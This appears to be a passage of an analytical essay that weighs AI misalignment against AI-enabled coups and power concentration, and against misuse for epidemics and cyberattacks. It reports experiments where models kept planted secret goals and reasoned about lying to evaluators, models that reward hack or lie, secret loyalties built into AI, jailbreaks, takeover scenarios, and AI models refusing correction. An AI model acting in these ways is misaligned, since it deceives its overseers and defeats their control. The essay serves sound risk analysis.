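According to Scher and colleagues, by late 2025 the leading models tended to lie to users and to "reward hack", which means scoring well on a task in a way its designers did not intend, despite developers' best efforts to prevent both. MIRI points to two experiments from 2024. In one, a model that Anthropic researchers had trained with secret instructions kept them secret during evaluation and reasoned, clumsily, about when to lie so that its evaluators would release it. In the other, the testing group Apollo Research reported similar behaviour in OpenAI's o1-preview.

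MIRI sees these results as early symptoms. It argues that the first systems to try deception will be bad at it, so observers will dismiss the behaviour while they can still see it. Training a model to stop showing suspicious reasoning may only teach it to hide that reasoning. People with lower estimates can reply that the testers caught the behaviour, which is the purpose of testing. Carlsmith expected ordinary tests to reveal many such problems before release, and he thought that training hard against visible misbehaviour might help a great deal. The Anthropic experiment is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because the researchers planted the secret instructions themselves. It indicates that a model can keep up a deception, but it gives little evidence of how often a model would develop one unprompted.

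Carlsmith's six steps make it easy to see where readers disagree. Suppose one reader takes the misbehaviour as a sign that safe systems are hard to build and raises the third step from 40% to 60%, which brings her total to 7.7%. Another decides that visible failures will make companies and governments respond in time and lowers the fourth step from 65% to 45%, which brings his total to 3.6%. A reader who makes both changes gets 5.3%, almost the same as Carlsmith's original total. These numbers are illustrative, but they show how the same tests can move two reasonable people to opposite sides of a 7.5% break-even.

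Clean test results would not rule out misalignment either. A misaligned system with long-term goals could behave well until it had a good chance of winning, as Carlsmith notes, so its record might look the same as a safe system's. The more likely someone already thought deception was, the less good behaviour should reassure them.

### How low the probability can fall

Scher and colleagues support their claim about 10% by comparing AI with nuclear power and other industries, where governments impose strict rules on risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. This is a good argument for acting on a 10% risk of extinction. It does not show that misalignment should come first, because a 10% chance of permanent dictatorship would also far exceed the risks governments allow in those industries.

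If a misalignment catastrophe has probability $p$ and would be $r$ times as bad as a rival risk with probability $c$, then misalignment has the larger expected loss as long as $p \times r$ is greater than $c$. The rival overtakes it when $p$ falls below $c/r$.

| Probability of the rival risk | Equally bad | Misalignment twice as bad | Misalignment ten times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (illustration) | 1% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
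| 6% (all AGI catastrophes except loss of control) | 6% | 3% | 0.6% |
| 18% (power centralization, Saeri and colleagues) | 18% | 9% | 1.8% |
| 21% (weapons and cyberattacks, Saeri and colleagues) | 21% | 10.5% | 2.1% |

The 6% comes from *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, an entry in an Open Philanthropy essay contest. The essay estimates that, if someone develops AGI by 2070, the chance of existential catastrophe is about 6% from loss of control and about 6% from all other AGI-related causes combined. If the two groups are equally severe, they rank equally, but the second combines several dangers, so misalignment would still be the largest single risk unless nearly all of the second 6% came from one of them.

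If all the outcomes were equally severe, even a 10% misalignment estimate would rank below the Delphi study's 18% and 21%. But equal severity is the wrong assumption for those two rows, because the study's threshold for a catastrophe is far lower than the permanent loss of humanity's future. If misalignment is ten times as severe, it stays first until its probability falls to about 2%. Misalignment can therefore rank first even at low estimates when the other risks are ones humanity could recover from. That ranking is much less secure against a permanent dictatorship, for which a severity ratio near 1 or 2 is easier to defend.

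Treating $c$ as fixed also hides a link between the two risks. A dictator can use a superintelligence to take power only if it obeys him. Suppose someone builds one, and human takeover follows in a fifth of the cases where alignment works. If alignment fails 90% of the time, human takeover has a 2% chance and misalignment is 45 times as likely. If alignment fails 10% of the time, human takeover has an 18% chance, and misalignment comes first only if it is more than 1.8 times as bad. The argument that would-be dictators will lose control too is therefore strong for someone who shares MIRI's pessimism, but someone who accepts only the 10% estimate cannot rely on it.

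The table ranks the risks by size, but a funder also needs to know how much of each risk extra effort would remove. If a given budget would cut the rival risk by twice the fraction that it would cut misalignment, every threshold in the table doubles. The Delphi panel expected mitigations to reduce all three risks by similar amounts, so expert opinion does little to distinguish them on this measure.

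## The case for putting concentration of power first

A funder who thinks misalignment is the biggest danger could still have reason to put concentration of power first, if so few people work on it that extra effort there would achieve more. In the podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (Filan, 2025), Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, ranked coups second in importance among the dangers of advanced AI, behind AI takeover. But he ranked them first as a place for additional effort once he took into account how neglected they are. He also put coups above terrorists using AI to make bioweapons, though he said he had not thought about that comparison in depth. He reasoned that very few people want to kill everyone, and nearly everyone with power has an interest in stopping them, while many people want more power and AI development is putting a small number of them in a position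 to take it.

### Coups without supporters

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) gives a detailed account of the danger. Even dictators today depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom might refuse an order. Davidson and colleagues consider AI that outperforms the best human experts at skills such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattack, and that can also control robots. A ruler with enough of these systems would not need the soldiers, civil servants and workers.

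They estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company could run between 1 million and 10 billion human-equivalent workers. They get this by dividing the company's expected computing power, about 10²³ calculations per second, by estimates of the human brain's, which range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. This assumes that AI will use computing power as efficiently as a brain does.

The first route to a coup is an AI workforce that is openly loyal to a leader. For example, a head of state might insist during a military crisis that robot soldiers obey the commander-in-chief. If the developers train the robots to follow both the law and the leader, without specifying which takes priority, the robots may carry out illegal orders.

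An AI system with a secret loyalty appears to serve an institution while working for someone else. A company head whose AI systems have replaced the human developers could order them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would make its successors loyal to him too, and eventually the military would buy some of them. Researchers have already trained models to hide a planted goal, but Davidson and colleagues acknowledged in April 2025 that such deception was still basic and easy to discover.

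The remaining route is exclusive access. Executives or officials might cite security to keep the strongest systems for themselves, then use them to design weapons, hack military robots or plan a political campaign against the courts and legislature. In Filan's interview, Davidson was much less sure that exclusive access would be enough on its own. He thought its most obvious use would be to get loyal systems into the army and government. Open loyalty, by contrast, needs no brilliant strategy, because anyone can see how a robot army that obeys one person could be used to take power.

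A plotter might need only a small part of the armed forces. Davidson drew on Naunihal Singh's argument in *Seizing Power* that soldiers in a coup mostly try to end up on the winning side. Plotters therefore capture radio stations and announce that the army is behind them, and if nobody contradicts them, the claim becomes true. By the same logic, Davidson thought it would be enough if 10% of military AI systems were secretly loyal to the plotter and the other 90% did nothing whenever the constitutional position was unclear.

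History supports some parts of this account better than others. Military coups almost never happen in mature democracies. Elected leaders also rarely dismantle the limits on their own power, but Davidson pointed to Venezuela and, more recently, Hungary. He had no close precedent for a company seizing its own country, only cases such as the fruit company that arranged a coup in a poor country. Davidson and colleagues make no claim about how many powerful people would attempt a coup, so their account explains how a coup could succeed but not how likely one is.

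People who put concentration of power first expect concentrated power to last. A ruler could replace even his closest allies with AI, strikes would lose their force, and the systems could go on pursuing his goals after his death. If the country that leads in AI gained dominance over all others, whoever seized that country might control the world.

### How much neglect can make up for

The argument from neglect requires comparing both the losses from each risk and the effort already going into reducing it. According to *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar's profile for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, updated in December 2025, a few dozen people are working to reduce the risk, and fewer do so full time. As of September 2025, Hadshar knew of only one public round of grants, worth $4 million.

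Davidson has claimed that the case for working on coups is strong even if a human takeover would be only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover. Suppose, for illustration, that AI takeover has a probability of 10% and human takeover 5%. The expected loss from human takeover is then a twentieth of that from AI takeover. To do as much good working on coups, an extra researcher would have to remove a fraction of the coup risk twenty times as large as the fraction of misalignment risk she could remove instead. If the fraction one more person can remove is inversely proportional to the number already working on the problem, and 40 people work on coups, Davidson's claim holds only if more than 800 work on misalignment. If the two takeovers were equally bad, the threshold would be 80.

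The assumption about extra people may overstate the value of more work on coups, since a field can be small partly because nobody yet knows what its members should do. 80,000 Hours ranks extreme power concentration among the world's most pressing problems, yet advises most people to keep it in mind rather than work on it for now. Publicising the danger could give ambitious people ideas or start a scramble for power, and more government oversight of AI companies could make a coup by a company executive harder but one by a government official easier.

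### The 10% objection

When Davidson announced the coup report on an online forum, a critic objected that his argument treated human takeover and AI takeover as separate. The critic argued that a person who seized power would end the race between AI developers, which causes much of the risk of AI takeover. If human takeover is only a tenth as bad as AI takeover, the critic wrote, it might be the best thing that could happen to humanity. More generally, by this argument, anyone who puts the probability of AI takeover above 10% should see making human takeover more likely as good.

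The threshold follows from a short calculation. Let $p$ be the probability of AI takeover, count the loss from an AI takeover as 1, and let $s$ be the loss from a human takeover on the same scale. Now raise the probability of human takeover by one percentage point and take that point evenly from all other futures. A share $p$ of it comes from futures that would have ended in AI takeover, so the change avoids a loss of $p$ and adds a loss of $s$. The expected loss changes by

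$$s - p,$$

which is negative, and therefore an improvement, whenever $p$ is greater than $s$. With $s$ = 0.1, the threshold is 10%.

For example, raising the probability of human takeover by 10 percentage points adds 1 weighted point of harm. Someone who puts AI takeover at 20% would expect that increase to displace 2 points of AI takeover, a net gain, while someone who puts it at 5% would expect it to displace only half a point, a net loss. Most public estimates from individual AI researchers are at or above 10%, so on the critic's terms the people most worried about misalignment should favor human takeover.

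### Which futures a coup would replace

The calculation assumes that a coup is as likely to replace a future with an AI takeover as any other future. A defender of the report replied that a coup would mostly replace futures without one. A plotter has to trust his AI systems to seize power for him, and he cannot easily ask people to supervise them, because most people oppose his plan. Misaligned systems would have an excellent opportunity to keep the power for themselves. If they hand it over to him instead, alignment was probably going well, and AI takeover was unlikely with or without the coup.

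To include this, let $k$ be the probability of AI takeover in the futures that a successful coup replaces, divided by the average probability of AI takeover, $p$. The share of the added point that comes from AI takeover is then $kp$, and the threshold becomes $s/k$. If AI takeover is half as likely as average in those futures, the 10% threshold doubles to 20%. If it is a quarter as likely, the threshold is 40%, and if it is a tenth as likely or less, no estimate of AI takeover can exceed the threshold.

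Another reply to the critic changes $k$ in the opposite direction. In a world where someone can take over the United States, society has failed to prevent something almost nobody wants, even though tools such as better security and audits of AI systems were available. That society has probably neglected alignment too, so AI takeover might be more likely there than average. If it were twice as likely, the threshold would fall to 5%. Both replies are plausible, since the first concerns how well the plotter's own systems behaved and the second concerns the society around them. No available evidence shows which effect is larger.

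The critic also assumes that a human ruler, once in power, is safe from AI. Like MIRI, Davidson and colleagues doubt this, because misaligned systems that helped a plotter win could remove him later. A coup in one country might not end a close international race either. Let $e$ be the chance that AI takes over after the coup anyway. The expected loss in a future with a coup rises from $s$ to $s + e(1-s)$, and the full threshold is

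$$p > \frac{s + e(1-s)}{k}.$$

With $s$ = 0.1, $k$ = 1 and a 20% chance of a later AI takeover, the threshold rises from 10% to 28%. If a coup does not reduce the chance of AI takeover, $e$ equals $kp$, so the coup only adds harm and there is no threshold.

Even someone above the threshold need not oppose work against coups, because many of the same measures directly reduce the risk of AI takeover. Audits that look for secret loyalties can also find misaligned goals, and security that stops an executive from tampering with a model also makes tampering harder for a misaligned AI. The prospect of a coup may itself raise the risk of AI takeover, since it gives rivals more to gain or lose in the race. It also lets a misaligned AI offer ambitious people power in exchange for more influence.

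Suppose someone puts the risk of AI takeover at 30% and accepts the critic's other assumptions. An audit programme that prevents one percentage point of human takeover then saves 0.1 weighted points but adds 0.3 points to the risk of AI takeover, a net loss of 0.2. The programme is still worthwhile if it also directly cuts that risk by more than 0.2 points. A measure that doesn't directly reduce the risk of AI takeover would not be worthwhile, and neither would one that increases it, as opposing a single central AGI project might.

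### Whether a human ruler would be worse than an AI

Davidson himself leans towards a ratio above 1, rather than the one tenth assumed in the dispute so far, though his rough research note gives no figure. He starts from the idea that evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty, while developers train AI to be honest, patient and kind, and can monitor its behaviour and even its reasoning far more closely than any society monitors its members. He would expect a random AI to have better values than a random person.

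The comparison is between a person and an AI that have each seized power, and both are probably worse than the average person or AI. An AI takeover suggests that training failed. Davidson thinks it mainly shows a failure to make the AI accept correction, and is only moderate evidence that the AI's other values are bad. An AI that wants roughly good things could still refuse to let anyone stop it. The people most likely to seize power tend to be self-obsessed and manipulative, and some are vengeful or sadistic. An AI indifferent to people would have no reason to make them suffer as an end in itself.

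Davidson also sees points against his conclusion. Future systems will probably do most of their training on automated tasks that reward productivity, such as software engineering. Systems driven to be productive might fill the future with activity that has almost no value to anyone. A secure dictator might also behave better than an insecure one. Autocrats imprison and torture opponents partly to stay in power, and 80,000 Hours notes that this motive would disappear if nobody could remove them, although spite and fanaticism might remain.

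Like MIRI, some readers of Davidson's note doubted that training gives an AI the intended goals, so an AI that took over might pursue something no human would recognise as good. It might also be much more likely than a dictator to cause extinction, since hardly any competent person wants humanity to end and most human desires involve other people. Under a dictator, the survivors would at least have some chance of recovery. One reader replied that every ruler so far has needed other people, and that a Hitler able to replace anyone with a machine might have killed more than 95% of humanity.

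Another reader argued that even a cruel dictator would care mainly about the people around him and would leave distant parts of the universe alone. But a ruler who wanted every available resource, or who had firm views on how everyone should live, would interfere there too. A human lifespan would also do little to limit his rule if AI can extend his life or preserve his policies after his death.

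The objection that matters most for the probabilities is that Davidson's argument may hold only if alignment is fairly easy, in which case an AI that takes over probably has mostly decent values. If alignment is hard, takeover is likelier and the AI's values are probably worse. People who give AI takeover a higher probability therefore tend to have reason to choose a lower $s$. This makes disagreement about the coup much wider than disagreement about $p$ alone would suggest.

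The table gives the probability of AI takeover above which an increase in the risk of human takeover would reduce the total expected loss. All its inputs are illustrative.

| Human takeover compared with AI takeover ($s$) | Critic's assumptions | AI takeover half as likely in the replaced futures | Twice as likely | Critic's assumptions, but 20% chance of AI takeover after the coup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
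| A tenth as bad | 10% | 20% | 5% | 28% |
| A quarter as bad | 25% | 50% | 12.5% | 40% |
| Half as bad | 50% | None | 25% | 60% |
| Equally bad or worse | None | None | None | None |

The critic's argument is strong for someone who thinks a human takeover would be a tenth as bad as an AI takeover. If it would be half as bad, the argument persuades only people who are very pessimistic about AI, unless coups mostly replace futures that were heading for AI takeover. If the two would be equally bad, the argument fails whatever the probabilities are.

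The ratio matters for ordinary policies as well. In the running example, a person who puts misalignment at 10% should adopt the policy only if concentration of power is less than two-thirds as bad as a misalignment catastrophe. The ratio can exceed 1 even if a human takeover preserves some of the future's value. If an AI takeover left 40% of that value intact and a human takeover left 25%, the losses would be 60% and 75%, and the ratio would be 1.25.

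### Concentration without a coup

A coup is only one way for a few people to gain lasting control. Qureshi, introducing a podcast episode with Hadshar, describes her view that power could become extremely concentrated without a dramatic end to democracy. Checks and balances evolved to work at human speed, and a small group with vast AI workforces might bypass them while elections continued but no longer decided much. 80,000 Hours adds that if AI companies paid most of a country's taxes, its government would have less reason to serve its citizens. Biased AI advisers could also make it harder for people to see what was happening and organise against it.

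The probability of a coup is a poor substitute for the probability of extreme concentration, which 80,000 Hours describes as a small number of people making all the important decisions about the future. Someone might give a coup a 4% probability, expect half of all coups to lead to permanent global control, and add 3% for slower routes to extreme concentration. Their total would be 5%, most of it from futures without a coup, and measures against robot armies would do little to reduce that larger part. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, proposes a framework for definitions and describes a recent dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War as a warning shot.

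The 2026 essay *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* treats both an AI-driven slide into authoritarian rule and a permanent economic underclass as forms of concentrated power. It argues that such an underclass could not last while voters keep their power, because they would demand that the government act. The greater worry is therefore that democracy itself fails, for example because a government pursues its opponents with AI agents that never leak, resign or refuse orders. Laws do not yet anticipate this, and legislatures and courts have adopted AI more slowly than the executive branch.

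The essay argues against a common proposal for preventing coups, which is to give AI systems a character that makes them refuse to take part. An AI in a classified setting sees too little of the world to know whether its task is part of a power grab, and the author does not want AI systems deciding for themselves when to leak state secrets. The essay instead recommends using AI as a monitor, since it can read every document and then have its memory erased, and giving legislators, courts, journalists and citizens access to strong models. Davidson and colleagues also want wider access, but they recommend that developers train systems to follow the law and to refuse to insert secret loyalties. Following such rules takes less judgement than deciding when to resist a coup, though a robot soldier could still be unable to check whether an order was legal.

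The essay's author also does not expect concentration of power to be the most likely disaster. If the arrival of AGI goes badly, the author guesses that many smaller failures will combine, with no single event or cause to blame. People who share that expectation have less reason to rank the three risks at all.

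## The case for putting misuse first

Taking over a country with AI would require systems that can replace soldiers and officials, which nobody has yet. People could cause mass harm by misusing much weaker systems. Some people already want to cause such harm, and the AI only has to do what they ask, so the danger does not depend on models developing goals of their own. A catastrophe from misuse could therefore come within a few years, before anyone builds an AI able to overpower humanity. Better alignment might even make it more likely, because a criminal also benefits from an AI that follows instructions well.

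Davidson's point that very few people want to kill everyone is a good reason to doubt that misuse will end humanity, but a weaker reason to doubt that it will cause smaller catastrophes. An extortionist or a government at war can do enormous damage without wanting everyone dead.

### How alignment can help the wrong people

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung look at two families of alignment techniques. In the first, people or another AI model rate a system's answers, and training pushes the system towards high-scoring answers. Companies use this method to make models helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness and honesty make a model more useful to poisoners as well as chemists. Harmlessness training should offset this, but users keep finding "jailbreaks", prompts that get around it, and a small amount of further training can undo it.

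The other family is representation engineering. Researchers find the pattern inside a model that corresponds to a trait such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken it, so the same tool can make a model more or less honest.

The extra risk depends on who can use each technique. Anyone with access to a model can try a jailbreak, but companies can refuse the access needed for further training. Representation engineering requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders lack unless someone steals or publishes the weights. The people best placed to misuse an aligned AGI are therefore its own developers, or a government that coerces them. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call this the most straightforward scenario, but it is the concentration-of-power risk described in the previous section. Only their argument about outside users, such as terrorists and criminals, supports putting misuse first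 in the narrower sense.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also argue that alignment need not, in principle, increase misuse. The philosopher Simon Friederich had claimed that it must, because a completely aligned AGI does whatever its operators want. They reply that this depends on whose goals the system shares. If it served everyone it could harm, it would take every potential victim's interests into account.

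Alignment also comes in degrees. A system might share human goals closely enough that it doesn't seize power, but follow instructions too imprecisely for anyone to use it in a complicated plot. A system with fixed goals would also be harder to redirect than one that adopts whatever its makers want next. But fixed goals can diverge from what people want, which brings back misalignment risk, and a half-aligned system could be both dangerous and easy to misuse.

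A very capable AGI that firmly aims to resist misuse might succeed. But customers want assistants that follow instructions, and many safety researchers want systems that accept correction. An AI that lets its overseers correct it may also let a thief redirect it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung see more promise in robustness research, which tries to keep a system's behaviour stable under unusual or hostile inputs. This research gives users no finer control over the system, so it would not obviously help them misuse it.

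Neither they nor anyone they cite estimates how much alignment work adds to misuse risk. Suppose some alignment work cuts misalignment risk by a fifth and adds 1 percentage point of misuse risk. If a misuse catastrophe is a tenth as bad as a misalignment catastrophe, the work is worthwhile for anyone who puts misalignment risk above 0.5%. If the two are equally bad, that threshold rises to 5%. The trade-off is therefore a weak objection to alignment work if misuse means a disaster that humanity recovers from, but a much stronger one if it means a permanent dictatorship.

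### The chance of an AI-assisted epidemic

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a December 2024 review, found that research on the subject was at an early stage and often speculative or weak in its methods. Forecasters and laboratory researchers have since produced some numbers.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 study in which 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025, so the higher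 figure was the relevant one by the experts' own reasoning.

The experts also estimated the effect of safeguards in a different scenario, where AI enables half of all non-experts to make a live influenza virus. They put the yearly risk at 1.25%, falling to 0.4% if companies kept their best models proprietary and protected them against jailbreaks, and if the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. These estimates are 0.95 and 0.1 percentage points above the 0.3% baseline, so the experts expected the safeguards to remove about nine-tenths of the risk added by AI.

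A laboratory trial suggests that there is a large gap between passing a written test and growing a virus. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the leading AI models of mid-2025 as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without their usual safety filters.

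The main outcome was completing all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, against 55.3%), and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Pooling the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

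The trial is better evidence against a huge effect than against a moderate one. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers also supplied the equipment and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. All the participants were novices, so the trial is no evidence of how much AI helps trained biologists. The models tested are now well over a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case.

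Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters to predict the outcome of a trial testing whether AI improves wet lab skills. The median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would finish the core tasks, more than five times the actual figure. After 65 of the forecasters learned the result, their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%. Before the follow-up, half of the full panel had given estimates between 0.005% and 1%, a 200-fold range. The median would rise to 0.7% if a later trial found 25% success with AI and 5% without.

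These forecasts count accidental laboratory leaks as well as attacks, so even the 0.2% is not purely a misuse probability. They also cast doubt on the 1.5%, because the median was still 0.3% in the survey's first round, which took place after o3 had matched the virologists. The forecasters were different people, and an outbreak in their survey could also qualify by causing $1 trillion in damage, but they evidently did not think a high test score had made the danger five times greater.

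### Faster evidence from cyberattacks

Cyberattacks need no laboratory, and the evidence points to much faster change there. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, measures how long a human expert would need for the hacking tasks that AI models can complete. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, that time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, faster than AISI's previous estimate of every 8 months. A new version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in 6 of 10 attempts, though the network had no defenders and the model started with access to it.

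AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke in on every run they completed, although AISI had not planted a route for them to find. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

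AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and no security team was there to respond. A configuration error also let the models reach protected internal systems from the start. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, but he said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

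Estimating the risk of misuse requires measuring how much the models would help a human attacker, which AISI did not test. Safeguards on public models should make that help harder to get, but perhaps not for long. AISI found that recent models with downloadable weights perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

AI-powered attacks are already causing disruption. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* mentions one that took some online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions offline for days. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that on the fifth day millions of benefit claimants still could not use many of the systems, and the government had not said who was responsible. The attack shows that serious harm can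 happen before AGI, but it was far below every catastrophe threshold in the surveys, and the services can be restored.

### The severity weight at which misuse falls behind

The earlier test for ranking misalignment against a rival risk also shows when misuse falls behind. If $m$ and $p$ are the probabilities of a misuse and a misalignment catastrophe over the same period, misuse ranks second when its severity as a share of misalignment's, $w$, is below

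$$w^{*} = \frac{p}{m}.$$

The Delphi panel estimated a 21% chance of catastrophes from weapons and cyberattacks by 2030 and about a 17% chance of those from misalignment. The two risks therefore rank equally when a misuse catastrophe is about 0.81 times as bad as a misalignment catastrophe, which is the threshold $w^{*}$. Misuse comes first if the two are equally bad, and second if misuse is 20% less bad. Under pragmatic mitigations, the panel's estimates are 12% and 9%, and the threshold is 0.75.

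The biological forecasts can be roughly extended to other periods. Without safeguards, AI raises the annual risk of a large epidemic by up to 1.2 percentage points, from 0.3% to 1.5%. With safeguards, it raises the risk by about 0.1 points. The table holds these rates constant and includes a hypothetical reader who gives misalignment a 0.2% chance over 5 years and 10% over 25 years because she expects dangerous systems to arrive late. It leaves out cyberattacks.

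| Period and safeguards | Added epidemic risk | Misalignment risk (illustration) | Misuse falls behind below a weight of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years, no safeguards | 5.9% | 0.2% | 0.03 |
| 5 years, safeguards | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.4 |
| 25 years, no safeguards | 26% | 10% | 0.38 |
| 25 years, safeguards | 2.5% | 10% | 4 |

A short horizon strengthens the case for putting misuse first because this reader expects most of the misalignment risk to come later. Over 25 years with safeguards, an epidemic would have to be four times as bad as a misalignment catastrophe for misuse to rank first. Someone who expects AGI within three years would see much less difference between the two horizons.

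Counting deaths can also favour misuse, depending on the method. If every event above a certain severity counts once, as on the Delphi scale, an epidemic with a million deaths weighs as much as extinction. If each death counts separately, extinction is about 80,000 times as bad as an epidemic that kills 100,000 people. Even the lowest threshold in the table, 0.03, would then require an epidemic that kills roughly 280 million. Misuse ranks higher under this second method if misaligned systems would take control without killing many people, because even a permanent loss of control would then add few deaths.

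The case for putting misuse first is weakest when only unrecoverable outcomes count. The weight $w$ then depends on how often each kind of catastrophe permanently destroys humanity's prospects. If 1 in 100 misuse catastrophes and half of misalignment catastrophes do so, $w$ is 0.02, which is below every threshold in the table. No survey, laboratory trial or hacking test measures these shares.

An epidemic could also do permanent damage indirectly, through the emergency powers a frightened country gives its government. If a tenth of misuse catastrophes led to a lasting dictatorship half as bad as extinction, the weight would rise from 0.02 to 0.12. That would put misuse first over five years without safeguards, but not in the other three cases.

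## One central AGI project or several

A government could create a central AGI project by merging the competing companies or by closing all but the leading one. In an analysis for Forethought, published in December 2024 and updated in March 2025, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson concluded that centralizing would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but that nobody should be confident either way. They considered western projects, by which they mean American ones, because they expect AGI to arrive too soon for developers outside the United States and China to matter.

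They consider how a central project would affect racing between Western companies, racing with China, information security and concentration of power. The two kinds of racing determine $a$ in the break-even formula, which is how much a central project would cut misalignment risk. Information security mostly affects misuse, and the effect on concentration of power is $b$.

### Racing between western companies

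Hadshar and Davidson doubt that removing western rivals would improve safety as much as it seems to. Teams within one project can race each other, and government rules could slow several companies down without merging them. Rivalry can also improve safety, because companies scrutinise each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible and, if customers can tell which products are safer, try to sell safer ones.

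The value of $a$ therefore depends on what would happen without a merger. Suppose a merger would cut misalignment risk by 20% compared with unregulated companies, and regulation alone would cut it by 10%. The merger then cuts the risk by only about 11% compared with regulated companies, which raises the running example's break-even from 7.5% to 13.5%.

A commenter on Forethought's post argued that the number of projects matters even without a race. Every attempt to build AGI is a gamble that might produce a misaligned system, and attacking humanity is probably easier than defending it, so one bad result could be enough for catastrophe. If each project has a chance $q$ of producing a misaligned system, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $n$ projects does so is

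$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

In the commenter's example, each attempt has a 5% risk of producing a misaligned system, so three projects have a 14.3% chance of producing at least one. Merging them into one project lowers that chance to 5%. This is a 65% reduction, far larger than any value of $a$ used so far.

Hadshar replied that more projects also mean more attempts to solve alignment, and that she feared a misaligned system with no rivals more than one surrounded by powerful aligned systems. Davidson also argued that one responsible company could change the situation for everyone, for example by sharing a solution to alignment or by showing that ordinary training makes AI seek power. If a single success is enough to protect everyone, catastrophe requires all the projects to fail, and its probability is $q^n$. With the same 5%, the probability for three projects is 1 in 8,000, so merging them into one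 would multiply the risk by 400.

Real projects probably fall between these extremes. They use similar methods and hire from the same pool of people, so they may succeed or fail together. If they always did, the number of projects would make no difference. Davidson thinks that one good project matters more now and for the next few years, but that this could reverse once AI can design world-ending weapons. The commenter doubts that companies would hand valuable secrets to competitors. The commenter later pointed out that several companies had released models that lied blatantly, including OpenAI's o3, and that people had used them anyway. Davidson agreed that this weakened the case for consumer pressure, but he still thought two projects were probably better than either one or six.

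### Racing with China

A country that is far ahead can slow down without being overtaken. Pooling western computing power might therefore make the race with China less intense, by speeding up the US and lengthening its lead. But China might merge its own projects in response, or try to hold the US back, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. A large government project might also be bureaucratic and slow to innovate. Even with a longer lead, politicians who had justified the project as a way to beat China might find it hard to pause at the most dangerous moment.

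Hadshar and Davidson could not tell whether centralising would speed up this race or slow it down. In the comments, they added that centralising would itself be a signal, because if the US government put all its resources into AGI, China would have more reason to believe that AGI was decisive and that the US meant to dominate. A reader objected that a project set up for safety would send a different signal. Hadshar and Davidson agreed but thought a project to beat China was much more likely.

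Another reader thought the most important effect had been overlooked, that centralising would greatly slow AI progress. This reader compared AGI with fusion power, where many small projects in the 1960s gave way to a few very large ones and progress almost stopped. Others replied that fusion was probably just hard, and that its difficulty caused the centralisation. If a central project were slower, it would have more time to solve alignment, which raises $a$, but a smaller lead over China, which lowers $a$. A single project would also be easier to halt, since fewer people would have to agree to stop it.

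### Information security

A central project would have fewer systems to protect and probably the best security the government could provide, but it would also be a more tempting target. One commenter supposed that hackers have a 50% chance of stealing a single project's model. If they split their effort among three projects, they might have a 33% chance against each, or a 70% chance of stealing at least one model. Hadshar answered that each option should be judged by whether its security is good enough, and that the US government could probably protect between two and five projects very strongly. She added that a central project might employ 1,000 people, compared with 300 across three companies, which would give spies more people to recruit.

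Information security enters the calculation mainly through misuse, because a stolen model could reach terrorists or criminals. If centralising cuts misuse risk by $d$ percentage points and $L_U$ is the severity weight of misuse, the break-even becomes

$$p^{*} = \frac{b\,L_C - d\,L_U}{a\,L_M}.$$

If centralising makes theft more likely, $d$ is negative and the break-even rises.

### Concentration of power

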